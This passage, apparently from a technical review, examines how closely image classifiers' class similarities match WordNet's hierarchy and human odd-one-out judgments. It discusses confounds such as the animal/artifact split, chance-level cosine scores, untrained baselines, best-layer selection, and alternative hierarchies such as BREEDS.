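The preprint of *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) gives scores for several standard ImageNet classifiers and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model that handles text and pictures. Random choices would score 33%.

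| | Coarse | Class boundary | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person against the other four | 61.9% | 89.2% | 65.9% |
| AlexNet | 38.4% | 49.8% | 44.3% |
| VGG-16 | 40.2% | 64.6% | 50.0% |
| Inception v3 | 36.1% | 82.3% | 35.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 46.5% | 91.9% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.3% | 89.9% | 61.3% |

ResNet-50 matches people at class boundaries but falls well short of them on coarse sets, where Inception v3 is barely above chance. These low scores don't necessarily contradict the strong evidence that classifiers separate animals from artifacts, which comes largely from mistakes between the classes a network represents as most similar. In a coarse set, all three pictures may be far apart, as with a hat, a boat and a lamp, and people often disagree about those too. The dot product may also lower the scores, because a picture with a long vector can seem similar to everything.

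Training without labels may help on coarse sets. A ViT-B classifier trained on ImageNet's labels scored 36.1% on them, while DINOv2, which trained without labels, scored 57.4%. DINOv2 also learned from a larger collection of pictures, so the lack of labels may not explain its higher score. Either way, the result is further evidence that a network doesn't need labels to learn broad groups.

The choice of classes may also matter. The preprint compares the four classifiers in the table with versions trained on Ecoset, a collection of about the same size with 565 classes chosen to reflect what people encounter in daily life. Muttenthaler and colleagues write that the Ecoset networks agree less with people in most settings, but in their figures each collection is ahead in six of 12 comparisons. Ecoset was ahead for three of the four networks on coarse sets, and ImageNet was ahead for three of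 the four at class boundaries, where ResNet-50 scored 91.9% with ImageNet and 63.9% with Ecoset. ImageNet's finer classes may help a network recognise class boundaries but not broad groups, although the two collections also contain different pictures.

### WordNet as a guide to human choices

Marjieh, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human-Aligned Representations with Contrastive Learning and Generative Similarity*, tested whether a network trained on WordNet's hierarchy would also agree better with people. Their measure treats two pictures as similar if they probably came from the same randomly chosen category, so pictures that share more levels of WordNet score higher. If every level split in two, pictures sharing one, two and three levels would score 2, 3 and 4.7.

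They trained one ResNet-50 to match the logarithm of this score. For comparison, they trained a second to bring pictures of the same class together and push different classes apart, and a third, without labels, to recognise altered copies of the same picture. The network trained on WordNet predicted people's odd-one-out choices best for all three kinds of set.

The result for coarse sets suggests that WordNet contains information about human similarity judgments that flat labels lack. The result for fine sets can't come directly from WordNet, since the WordNet target is the same for all three pairs of pictures. It may be a side effect of training, which might, for example, preserve more of the variation within each class. Some of the advantage on coarse sets could have a similar cause.

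### Training on human-like similarities

Muttenthaler and colleagues also trained networks to agree with people, without using WordNet's hierarchy. They started from an existing set of 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people, covering 1,854 objects. The procedure, which they call AligNet, had three steps:

1. They took SigLIP, a network trained on pictures with text, and fitted a linear transformation of its features to predict the human choices.
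2. They used the transformed features to sort ImageNet's pictures into 500 clusters, drew 10 million sets of three pictures, and estimated how likely people would be to choose each one. Two pictures in each set came from the same cluster.
3. They trained other networks to reproduce these estimates.

Afterwards, all the networks scored between 65.7% and 68.6% on coarse sets, higher than the 61.9% for people. But the human figure comes from comparing one person with the majority of the other four, and a network that always predicts the most common answer can beat a typical individual. On fine sets, the networks scored between 58.9% and 62.9%. The supervised classifiers improved little at class boundaries, where they were already close to the human figure.

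The networks' representations also moved towards WordNet's broad groups. Muttenthaler and colleagues used WordNet to define basic categories and the larger categories containing them. Pictures from the same basic category moved closer together, pictures that shared only a larger category moved somewhat closer, and pictures from different larger categories moved apart. In a ViT-B classifier, for example, lizards had been close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, but after the training they were closer to other animals.

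This suggests that WordNet's broad groups reflect how people judge similarity, since its categories were not a training target. The support is indirect because SigLIP had already learned from text, which contains much the same categories. But the human choices also seem to have mattered. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a control network the same way but without fitting SigLIP to human choices. When they asked people about cases where the two networks disagreed, every participant sided more often with the one based on human choices.

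The training also improved every network's performance on each of four tests built from BREEDS. In these tests, a network has to recognise a superclass from subclasses it hasn't seen, such as "dog" from new breeds.

The first step, a linear transformation, raised SigLIP's agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a human ceiling of 66.7%. Such a transformation can stretch, shrink and mix existing features, but it can't add information about a picture. SigLIP's features must therefore have already contained much of what people use to judge similarity, even though ordinary distances between them gave it too little weight. Other networks could likewise contain information about the WordNet hierarchy even if the distances between their features correlate poorly with it.

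## What can make the agreement look larger

A network can score higher against WordNet without capturing more of the hierarchy. The most important cause is probably the split between animals and artifacts, which can produce a high correlation by itself.

### One broad split

A network could separate the animals in the eight-class tree from the artifacts and make no other distinctions. The similarity would then be 1 for the 12 pairs within a branch and 0 for the 16 pairs that join an animal to an artifact, so a corgi would be as close to a robin as to a beagle.

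The average tree distance is 136/28, or 34/7. The four pairs at distance 2 are 20/7 below this average, and the eight pairs at distance 4 are 6/7 below it. The other 16 pairs have a similarity of 0, so they add nothing to the numerator of Pearson's formula, which is

4 × (−20/7) + 8 × (−6/7) = −128/7 = −18.29

The sums of squares in the denominator are 59.43 for the tree, as before, and 12 × 16/28 = 6.86 for the network. This gives

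r = −18.29 / √(59.43 × 6.86) = −0.91

or an agreement of 0.91 once the sign is reversed. The earlier example network scored only 0.86, even though it recovered all four small groups and placed dogs near birds. Spearman correlation widens the gap, with 0.97 for the network that knows one distinction and 0.68 for the other.

Since 0.91 squared is 0.82, whether a pair crosses the top split accounts for 82% of the variation in tree distance here. The share is probably smaller in ImageNet, where the branches have many more levels and uneven depths. Researchers can easily calculate it from the correlation between WordNet's matrix and one that has a 1 for every pair in the same branch and a 0 for every other pair. That correlation shows how much of a network's score the top split alone could produce. It isn't a pass mark, because a network can score below it and still contain finer structure.

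*Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (Vera, 2026) shows the same effect in real data. It reanalyses an experiment in which 520 adults saw examples of a new word, such as three Dalmatians, and picked the other things it could name from 24 pictures. Eight of the pictures came from the same broad domain as the examples. Across all 24 pictures, people were less likely to pick those further from the examples, and this held for distances measured in each of ten representations, including raw pixels. Within the eight related pictures, raw pixels no longer predicted the choices in the expected direction. For one trained network, the slope relating choices to distance shrank from −7.56 to −0.20. The two slopes are not on exactly the same scale, but most of the apparent success clearly came from telling the domains apart.

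The simplest way to deal with the top split, between animals and artifacts, is to calculate the correlation separately within each branch. Another is to partial out the split by subtracting from each entry, in both matrices, the average for its kind of pair (same branch or different branches), and then correlating what remains.

| Pearson agreement with tree distance | Network with one split | Earlier example network |
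|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Animals only | undefined | 0.99 |
| Artifacts only | undefined | 1.00 |
| Top split partialled out | undefined | 0.78 |

The undefined entries arise because the first network's similarities don't vary within a branch. With a little random noise, they would average about 0.

Partialling out the top split still leaves the effect of the next-largest division, such as dogs against other animals, so the third remedy is to report agreement at each level separately. Huang and colleagues did this for AlexNet and found an agreement of 0.65 between superclasses and 0.38 within them.

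### Scores above zero for unrelated matrices

Some scores are high even when two matrices have nothing to do with each other. Suppose every entry in both is a random number between 0 and 1. The product of two matching entries averages 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the square of an entry averages 1/3. With many entries, the uncentred cosine is therefore close to

(1/4) / (1/3) = 0.75

Pearson correlation subtracts the averages first, so it is close to 0.

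The cosine expected by chance also depends on how spread out the entries are. For two unrelated matrices that both have mean m and standard deviation s, it is m²/(m² + s²). With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected cosine is 0.96. A sparse matrix, with a 1 in 5% of its cells and a 0 in the rest, has an expected cosine of only 0.19 with an unrelated matrix of uniform random numbers between 0 and 1.

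This problem affects the Similarity Alignment Index, the uncentred cosine that Filus and Żarski use to compare networks with WordNet. They found lower values for confusion matrices than for class templates, and attributed the gap to the confusion matrices being sparse. The calculation above supports that explanation, so the gap is not evidence that the networks' mistakes follow WordNet less closely than their templates do.

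WordNet's matrix stays the same throughout training, so any change in the index must come from the network. A constant chance value could not produce the early surge in agreement, but the chance value can change as the spread of the network's similarities changes. For example, if a few pairs become extremely similar, rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 lowers all the other entries.

Other evidence suggests that the surge is real. It also appeared with other measures, including the structural similarity index, which compares small windows of the matrices and accounts for how their entries vary together around their averages. Filus and Żarski also trained a vision transformer with a learning rate so high that it barely learned, and its templates mostly agreed much less with WordNet. The changes over training are therefore informative, but the height of the curve is hard to interpret without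 also reporting a correlation.

One general remedy is to shuffle the data and measure how much similarity remains by chance. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) needed to do this in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* because they described pictures with lists of non-negative numbers. Any two such lists have a positive cosine unless no position is non-zero in both. To correct the original score, they shuffled the pictures in one network's lists, recalculated the similarity and used the result as the basis for the correction.

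In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) turn this into a procedure for any measure. They find the score that only a small share of shuffles exceed, set lower scores to 0 and rescale the rest so that a perfect match still scores 1. If that threshold were 0.76 and the rescaling linear, a raw score of 0.80 would become (0.80 − 0.76)/(1 − 0.76), or about 0.17.

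Centring does not always remove chance agreement. The chance value of centred kernel alignment grows with the number of features relative to the number of items. If all features were independent and equally strong, two unrelated networks with 2,048 features each would score roughly 2,048/(1,000 + 2,048) = 0.67 on 1,000 classes. Real features overlap heavily, which lowers this figure, and leaving out the diagonal removes most of the effect. Measures that count shared neighbours have a much lower chance value. Two unrelated lists of a class's 30 nearest neighbours among the other 999 classes share 3% of their members on average.

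### Untrained networks

Shuffling the class names tests whether a score exceeds chance, but not whether training produced it. To test the effect of training, researchers need an untrained baseline, which repeats the measurement on the same pictures and layer in a network with the same architecture but random weights.

A random network can pass the shuffle test because its filters, though arbitrary, still respond similarly to pictures with similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

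*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) shows that two random networks can have similar matrices just because both matrices follow the similarities between the input pictures. After a correction for those similarities, the first layers of two random ResNets had a similarity of 0.43 on 20 CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 0.72 for a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) reports that this correction does not remove a separate confound, which arises from symmetries in the set of stimuli.

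Simple picture features are unlikely to explain most of the agreement in trained networks. Brust and Denzler's features had a correlation of roughly 0.2 with WordNet. If a network agreed with WordNet only through those features, its correlation could not exceed that, and AlexNet's is 0.56. However, the two correlations were measured on different pictures, and a random network may pick up statistics that those features miss. The baseline also matters more for some measures than for others, as Horta and colleagues found with an untrained VGG-16.

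### Untrained controls in 2026

Vera included a randomly initialised ResNet-50 in the study of word learning. Its rank correlation with each of two sets of human similarity judgements was 0.11, while seven of the eight trained networks scored between 0.39 and 0.70. Vera had decided in advance to require only a positive correlation, so the untrained network passed along with the trained ones. Its distances also predicted which related pictures people would pick, more strongly than the distances from two trained networks did. A positive result alone is therefore weak evidence of learning, although the size of the correlation separated most trained networks from the untrained one.

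Mahner and colleagues broke down the similarities in each of 162 vision models into 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. Trained models' scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Untrained networks, raw pixels and random noise all scored near the bottom of the scale.

In a third study, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation*, Leutenegger (2026) re-examined his earlier finding that an untrained network matched activity in V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input, better than a trained one. The data were brain scans of three people who had viewed 720 pictures. In the original analysis, the untrained network's correlation was higher by 0.030. When Leutenegger standardised each network feature across the pictures, the trained network's was higher by 0.011.

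He then tried every combination of four ways to normalise the features, three distance measures and three ways to normalise the brain responses. Some combinations are mathematically equivalent, which leaves 28 distinct analyses. Five clearly favoured the untrained network, nine clearly favoured the trained one, and 14 were inconclusive. In a second dataset of eight people, none of the 28 favoured the untrained network when he used that dataset's standard normalisation. When he used the raw brain responses, the untrained network's advantage returned, at 0.116, and appeared in all eight people.

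The untrained network's matrix matched the brain data better than the trained network's because of an average response pattern common to all the pictures. If this pattern stays in the data, the correlation between two pictures' responses depends heavily on how strongly each picture drives V1 as a whole, which depends on contrast. Overall response strength dominated the untrained network's matrix even more than the trained network's, so the better match had little to do with what the pictures show.

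An "untrained" network can be set up in more than one way. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature by its running average and spread. Leutenegger compared a random network that kept the default values for these with one whose values were calibrated on real pictures. In one person's data, the two networks' correlations differed by 0.047, more than the gap between the untrained and trained networks.

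These results apply only partly to WordNet. WordNet has no scanner noise or average brain response, so the part of Leutenegger's problem that comes from brain data can't arise. The rest still can, because class means also have a common pattern unless researchers subtract it. Vera's comparison with human judgements is the closest guide, since people's judgements partly follow WordNet's broad groups, whereas V1 responds mainly to simple features such as edges. Mahner and colleagues measured agreement between networks, so their result suggests that training creates common structure but doesn't show that this structure matches a hierarchy.

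Leutenegger's study also supports adding a baseline that uses no network. He fitted picture features to brain responses and tested the fit on new pictures. Each picture's average brightness and local contrast predicted V1 responses better than the trained network's 32 features did, with a correlation of 0.081, against 0.064 for the network. Average colour and GIST would be natural equivalents for WordNet.

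### Different features with the same distances

Even a network that scores higher than its untrained baseline may have learned something other than what the score suggests. *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) showed that two systems can have nearly the same similarity matrix while relying on completely different features.

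One VGG-16 was trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. A second was trained with a single pixel added to every picture, at a position that indicated its class. The ten positions were chosen so that classes far apart in the first network had pixels far apart in the picture. The second network learned to use only the pixel, classifying pictures perfectly with it and no better than chance without it.

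On pictures that contained the pixel, the two networks' matrices matched almost as well as those of two normally trained networks. The match was much weaker when the pixel positions were unrelated to the first network's distances or reversed them, and it was weak on pictures without the pixel. The high score therefore came from the arrangement of the pixels and not from anything the networks had in common.

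In that experiment, the researchers copied the distances from the first network, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Their fourth study removed this objection by placing the pixels according to the category hierarchy alone. It used a well-known set of pictures in six categories, including human and animal faces and bodies. Pixels for living things were close together and far from those for inanimate things, and faces and bodies had their own areas within the living group. A network trained on these pixels matched activity in human inferior temporal cortex, a later visual area, as well as a network trained on ordinary pictures did. The match was significantly weaker when the pixels were placed at random.

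Any cue whose distances follow the category hierarchy, such as texture, colour or background, could have the same effect. The problem is more direct for WordNet than for the brain. A network trained on images containing pixels arranged by WordNet's hierarchy would probably agree with WordNet but be unable to recognise an animal. Real photographs don't contain such pixels, but related classes tend to have similar textures and surroundings, and networks use backgrounds when the object is missing.

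Whether this undermines agreement with WordNet depends on the claim. Dujmović and colleagues point out that some philosophers accept holism, the view that a representation gets its content from its relations to other representations. On that view, two systems with the same distances represent the same things, whatever features they use. A researcher can also accept the result of the pixel experiments and still claim that a network's distances resemble WordNet's. But to claim that the network has learned what mammals have in common, the researcher needs to identify the features responsible. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that RSA is useful for rejecting a proposed model but misleading for selecting one.

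Other work also suggests that similar distances between representations need not mean similar processing. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a test in which researchers generated pictures that produced the same representations in one network as the originals. On the original pictures, centred kernel alignment missed a difference in the features that two networks used, but on the generated pictures their similarity dropped sharply. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), small networks learned to output two features of varying difficulty. Networks trained on the same pair of features should have had the most similar representations, but the difficulty of the features distorted this pattern. If the broad distinctions in ImageNet are easier to learn, they could dominate the similarities between a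 classifier's representations in the same way, even when it computes the finer distinctions just as reliably.

Agreement also isn't transitive. Two matrices can each have a correlation of 0.7 with a third and no correlation with each other. *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain*, a review, describes a case where people's behaviour and their brain scans had strikingly different similarity structures, yet both correlated strongly with the same networks. So even if a network agrees with WordNet and WordNet agrees with people, the network may still disagree with people.

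### The weight of the dog breeds

ImageNet's 120 dog breeds can make the agreement look larger within the animal branch, as the top split does overall. Dog pairs are 9% of all animal pairs, and WordNet places them unusually close together. Suppose pairs of breeds have a mean Wu-Palmer similarity of 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and all other animal pairs have a mean of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.12. These values are invented, but they are roughly what WordNet's depths suggest.

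A network that only distinguished dogs from other animals would have a correlation of about 0.53 with WordNet among the animals. With 12 breeds instead of 120 and the same averages, the correlation would be less than 0.1. So a large part of AlexNet's correlation of 0.70 among living things could come from one well-learned group, although probably not all of it.

The obvious check is to recalculate the score several times, each time keeping only a few randomly chosen breeds. Another option is to give each superclass equal weight, which keeps all the data. Neither method is more correct, and a score over all 1,000 classes still accurately describes that list. But readers will usually take "agreement among animals" to mean animals in general, which ImageNet's list represents poorly.

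### Matrices in WordNet order

Many papers support their scores with a picture of the similarity matrix. Filus and Żarski, for example, place animals in the upper left corner and artifacts after them, so related classes form bright squares along the diagonal. This order can't create squares in an unrelated matrix, so in that respect it is safer than sorting the classes by the network's own similarities.

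In a similarity matrix with classes in WordNet order, readers mostly notice the largest squares, which show the split between animals and artifacts. The size of a square also reflects how many classes ImageNet has in a group, so dogs look more important than primates. Position can mislead too, because the last animal and the first artifact sit side by side despite being far apart in WordNet. The two halves of any branch can also swap places, so even a binary tree with eight classes has 128 correct orders.

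Pictures of class-similarity matrices are better for finding exceptions than for judging overall agreement. In matrices from networks trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, Filus and Żarski noticed fire hydrants and road signs in the same square as vehicles. They also saw more similarities between unrelated classes late in ResNet-18's training. Neither detail would be visible in a single score. To judge the squares themselves, a reader needs to see the untrained network's matrix with the classes in the same order and the same colour scale.

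### Choosing the best score

A study that tests 27 layers with six WordNet formulas and three ways to compare vectors can produce 486 scores. If the researchers publish only the highest score, it will overstate the typical agreement.

Choosing the layer with the highest score makes the agreement look larger, partly by chance. Gröger and colleagues show that when there is no real relationship, the expected maximum of M scores can exceed their average by an amount that grows with √(log M). Deeper networks can therefore seem to agree better just because they have more layers to choose from.

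Picking the best layer inflates the correlation only slightly when all 1,000 ImageNet classes are compared. Shuffled correlations probably have a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the best of 27 independent layers would be about two standard deviations above average, or 0.02, which is negligible next to a correlation of 0.5. The effect matters much more for finer comparisons. A group of 22 classes has only 231 pairs, so the standard deviation is at least 0.07 and the best of 27 layers could reach 0.13 or more by chance. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces both the 0.02 and the 0.13.

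Real differences between the options usually affect the score more than chance does. The example network's scores, for instance, ranged from 0.68 to 0.96. Several earlier results depend on such choices, including Horta and colleagues' linkage rule, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' processing steps, and the loss kernel's localisation setting.

The best protection against inflated agreement is to choose the analysis in advance. Leutenegger wrote down 88 predictions before running the analyses and reported all 24 that failed. If researchers can't know the right layer in advance, they can choose it using half the classes and report the score for the other half. They can also repeat the entire selection on every shuffled copy of the data and compare the highest score from the real data with the highest scores from the shuffled copies. Each shuffle has to move whole classes, as in the Mantel test.

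Gröger and colleagues applied such corrections to earlier work, which had reported that vision and language networks become more alike overall as they grow. Most of that trend disappeared, but the networks still agreed on which items are near neighbours. This result comes from comparing networks with each other, so it doesn't show how correction would change a network's measured agreement with a fixed hierarchy like WordNet.

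### A minimum set of controls

A convincing study of agreement with WordNet needs at least the following:

1. A centred score without the diagonal, reported for all pairs, within animals, within artifacts and within finer groups, next to the score that the top split would get alone.
2. The same scores for several untrained networks of the same architecture and for simple picture features such as colour.
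3. A repeat of the analysis with only a few dog breeds.
4. A layer, measure and settings that the researchers fixed in advance or chose on separate classes, with a shuffle test that moves whole classes and repeats any selection.
5. If the claim is about concepts and not only distances, a test on pictures that lack the most likely shortcut, such as the background.

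## What can make the agreement look smaller

A network can score low against WordNet even when it represents how its classes are related. WordNet may group things by something other than appearance, or the calculation may fail to detect structure in the network's representations. Random error can also lower a score, but probably explains little of the gap.

### Groups that don't look alike

WordNet organises word meanings, and it groups many artifacts by what they are for. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) gives the example of "covering", which includes both umbrellas and roofs. It also includes window shades, pyjamas and football helmets. Roofs and umbrellas don't look alike, so a network that correctly represents them as different gets a lower score for agreement with WordNet. This fits the finding by Huang and colleagues that AlexNet agrees with WordNet less among artifacts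 than among living things.

WordNet places a parking meter closer to a dog than to a traffic light. Bertinetto and colleagues noticed that bubbles, traffic signs and traffic lights sit under "sphere" and "sign", which WordNet treats as abstract concepts. A traffic light therefore shares only the top concept, "entity", with a parking meter, while a dog and a parking meter share the more specific concept "whole".

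Biological groups can also conflict with appearance. According to *Combinaison d'information visuelle, conceptuelle, et contextuelle pour la construction automatique de hierarchies* (2013), the shortest path in WordNet from whale to human is 7 nodes, compared with 11 from whale to shark. Brust and Denzler point to orchids and sunflowers, which don't look much alike but are close in WordNet because both are flowers.

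### The BREEDS revision

Santurkar and colleagues wanted to test networks on new kinds of familiar objects. They needed superclasses whose members look alike, so they edited WordNet by hand. Their rules were that a group should reflect visual characteristics and that equally specific groups should be equally far from the top of the hierarchy.

They deleted abstract concepts such as "covering", moved their children elsewhere, merged overly fine levels and added placeholder levels where a branch was too shallow. This put "dog" at the same level as "cat" and "flower", although WordNet's dog branch is 25 times as large as its cat branch. They also grouped traffic lights with man-made structures, kept only one parent for each concept, and left out classes that didn't fit anywhere.

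To check the result, Santurkar and colleagues showed people pictures from two unnamed superclasses and asked them to sort new pictures into the two groups. People did better with the BREEDS superclasses than with superclasses that other researchers had derived from the original WordNet by automatic clustering. The comparison somewhat favours BREEDS, because the older superclasses varied greatly in breadth and sometimes overlapped. For example, 49 ImageNet classes, including bow ties and diapers, belonged to both "covering" and "commodity".

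BREEDS also groups some objects that look different. Its "instrument" superclass, for example, contains an upright piano, a padlock, a syringe and an abacus. A network could represent these objects differently because they look different, and this would lower its measured agreement with the hierarchy.

### Scores under other hierarchies

Comparing one network's similarity matrix with both WordNet and BREEDS would show how much of the gap the revision closes. Santurkar and colleagues didn't make this comparison, and Shen and colleagues used only BREEDS.

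The closest evidence comes from *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020), which replaced a network's final layer with a decision tree. Each class keeps its template, and each group gets the average of the templates below it. At each branching point, the network assigns a probability to each branch, and a class's probability is the product of the probabilities along its path. Wan and colleagues trained the networks with an extra loss that rewards the right path, and compared WordNet's tree with one built by clustering the network's own templates. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy, including on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes.

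| Pictures | Ordinary final layer | Tree from templates | WordNet tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.97% | 94.82% | 94.37% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.92% | 77.09% | 74.08% |
| TinyImageNet | 64.13% | 64.23% | 60.26% |

Accuracy is up to four percentage points lower with the WordNet tree than with the tree built from templates. Wan and colleagues attribute this to WordNet grouping classes by concept instead of appearance. In WordNet a bird is closer to a cat than to a plane, but in photographs birds and planes often both appear against the sky.

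This is decent evidence that WordNet's groups fit the network's features less well than the other tree's groups do, but the comparison isn't neutral. The other tree was built from the network's own weights, so it was almost bound to fit the features. It also splits classes into two groups at a time, while a WordNet concept can have many children.

### Coral reefs, mushrooms and green snakes

Filus and colleagues examined pairs of classes that a network represents as similar but WordNet places far apart. For each pair, they looked for the photographs of one class that were most and least similar to the other class's template.

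- **Coral reef and rock beauty.** EfficientNetV2 links the reef to a fish that lives there. The least similar photographs were a reef seen from a distance and a fish out of water, which supports habitat as the explanation.
- **Bolete and coral reef.** Boletes are mushrooms, and a cluster of them resembles a cluster of corals. Filus and colleagues attribute this link to shape.
- **Toucan and green mamba.** MaxViT links a bird with a snake, possibly because both have green markings and appear in similar surroundings.
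- **Robin and stage.** MaxViT also links robins to concert stages. Filus and colleagues suggest that both often appear against the sky, and that some instruments look like the branches robins sit on.

These explanations are plausible, but they are based on only a few photographs per link. Editing the photographs, for example by moving the fish to a plain background, would test the explanations properly.

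The reef link doesn't seem specific to one network. Bersch and colleagues averaged the template similarities of ten classifiers and also found coral reef among marine organisms. In the same average, holster was close to weapons. BREEDS puts holsters with scabbards under "sheath", so even the revised hierarchy doesn't link holsters to guns.

A link can look wrong without lowering a network's Similarity Depth. Toucans and green mambas are both vertebrates, so their shared ancestor is at depth 9. MaxViT's links have an average depth of about 7, so linking these two raises its score. Coral reef and rock beauty share only "object", at depth 3, so linking them lowers the score even though the link is easier to justify.

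The method can also create odd links, because it connects every class to another even if the list contains nothing similar. Mini-ImageNet has few reptiles, for example, so the green mamba has few similar classes to link to. Filus and colleagues found that dividing the classes into clusters first sometimes removed meaningless links.

### When a link is a fault

If a network links two classes because of a real similarity that "is a kind of" can't express, the mismatch with the hierarchy comes from a limit of WordNet. Wan and colleagues note that WordNet has no concept for being cylindrical, which pencils and wires share, or for being found on water, which fish and boats share. The resemblance between boletes and corals is of this kind, and it is harmless unless it makes the network confuse the two.

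Single labels cause a related problem. A photograph of a rock beauty usually also shows part of a reef, but its label names only the fish. Brust and Denzler give the example of deer and forests, which are far apart in WordNet. Full descriptions of the pictures, such as a deer standing among trees and a forest with many trees and bushes, would be much closer. A network that represents such photographs as similar reflects a real similarity between them, even if deer and forests are different kinds of thing.

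The same link becomes a fault if the network relies on the surroundings to recognise the object. Bersch and colleagues found that placing objects on plain backgrounds lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points, so networks rely mainly on the object, but the usual background helps. A network that identifies rock beauties partly by the reef should be less accurate when the fish is in a bare tank.

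*LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence about which links are useful for unfamiliar kinds of pictures. The researchers argue that a network that mistakes an ostrich for a crane has probably learned about long legs and necks, while one that mistakes it for a lion may have learned about grass. Of these features, only the legs and neck are likely to help with a drawing of an ostrich.

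To test this, they measured the average WordNet distance between the predicted and correct classes in each of 75 models' mistakes on ImageNet, then correlated it with the models' accuracy on five other sets of pictures. They repeated the analysis with 75 other hierarchies, each made by clustering one model's class means into 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 groups. The table gives the size of the correlations.

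| Test pictures | WordNet | Average of 75 model hierarchies | Best of the 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2, very similar to ImageNet | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet-R, artistic renditions | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| ImageNet-A, chosen to be difficult | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| ObjectNet, objects in unusual settings | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

WordNet does better than all 75 alternatives on the four sets that differ most from ImageNet. This would be surprising if WordNet were a poor guide to vision. Some of the links that WordNet lacks probably depend on features of ImageNet's photographs that other pictures don't share.

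The advantage could have other causes. Clustering may produce a cruder hierarchy than linguists do. The 75 models also include 39 trained with captions, which tend to do better on unusual pictures and may have learned WordNet-like groups from language. Much of the correlation could come from the difference between these 39 models and the 36 trained on labels.

Shi and colleagues also trained new final layers with soft labels from different hierarchies. Labels from WordNet raised ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 31.9% to 35.1%, while labels from hierarchies clustered from four models, including ResNet-18 itself, raised it to between 32.4% and 33.7%. WordNet also gave the largest gains on sketches and ObjectNet, but not on ImageNet-A. These results are more direct evidence that WordNet contains useful information that the models' own groupings lack.

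### A feature that all classes share

The calculation can also lower the score of a network that has learned the hierarchy perfectly. If each class in the eight-class tree again has one feature for every link above it, the cosines are 0.67 for corgi and beagle, 0.33 for corgi and robin, and 0 for corgi and truck. The cosines correlate perfectly with the tree's path lengths.

Adding a feature that has the same value, √97 (about 9.8), in all eight classes changes the cosines to 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. They look almost identical, but their correlation with the tree is still perfect because they all changed by the same linear rule.

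The shared feature lowers the correlation if the classes differ in the strength of their other features. Suppose those other features are twice as strong for beagle, jay, bus and coffeepot as for the other four classes. This difference would not change the cosines if there were no shared feature. With the shared feature, corgi has a cosine of 0.970 with truck but only 0.967 with beagle, and the correlation over all 28 pairs falls to 0.51. Subtracting the average of all eight vectors from each one raises the correlation to 0.96.

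A feature shared across classes is probably not a serious problem in AlexNet's last layer. Huang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.21 between the layer's class means, so most of the correlations are not close to 1.

### A curved relationship

Pearson correlation is also lower when a network's similarities follow the tree along a curve instead of a straight line. Suppose the similarity is 0.5 for the closest classes and halves with each extra level between the classes and their common ancestor. In the eight-class tree, the agreement is 0.98. In a similar tree with ten levels and 1,024 classes, it is only 0.58, even though the network puts every pair in the right order. Most pairs in the larger tree are far apart and have similarities near 0, so their similarities barely differ even when their distances do.

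Spearman correlation is 1.00 in both cases. Brust and Denzler chose rank correlation partly because many of their similarities came from distances, which need not be linearly related. But a curved relationship can't explain every moderate score, because the correlations of 0.44 to 0.49 that Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found in GoogLeNet are already rank correlations.

### Too few pictures

Class means from a small number of pictures are noisy. Suppose the true class means match the eight-class tree exactly, but the network has 100 features, and each varies from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 1. To compare two classes, multiply their matching features and add up the products. The true similarities have a variance of 0.53 across pairs. Using m pictures per class adds an error with a variance of 6/m + 100/m², so the expected agreement is roughly

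√[0.53 / (0.53 + 6/m + 100/m²)]

The measured agreement is 0.30 with five pictures per class, 0.88 with 50 and 0.99 with 500. The exact values depend on the invented amount of variation, but they show that a small sample can make the agreement look low even when the hierarchy is perfect.

### Whether noise explains the gap

If noise explained AlexNet's whole gap from WordNet, repeating the measurement with fresh noise should give a very different similarity matrix. Noise lowers a perfect correlation to the square root of the measurement's reliability (the correlation between two such repeats). For noise alone to lower it to 0.56, the reliability would have to be 0.56², or about 0.31.

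AlexNet's correlations with Huang and colleagues' other five networks are all above 0.89, so the reliability is probably much higher. If it is 0.89, correcting for noise raises AlexNet's correlation with WordNet only from 0.56 to 0.59 (0.56/√0.89).

The networks also seem to depart from WordNet in the same way. Suppose two networks each have a correlation of 0.56 with WordNet and 0.89 with each other. After removing what WordNet predicts, the correlation between them is

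(0.89 − 0.56²) / (1 − 0.56²) = 0.84

Most of the gap is therefore systematic. The argument's main weakness is that all six networks used the same 50 pictures per class, so errors in the class means could also raise the agreement between networks. Comparing matrices from two separate halves of the pictures would measure this error. It could explain the whole gap only if matrices from separate sets of 50 pictures correlated at about 0.31, which seems unlikely.

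The agreement between networks also covers all pairs of classes, so it depends heavily on broad groups. Noise could matter more within the 19 superclasses, where AlexNet's average correlation with WordNet was 0.38. Testing this would require comparing the networks within each superclass too.

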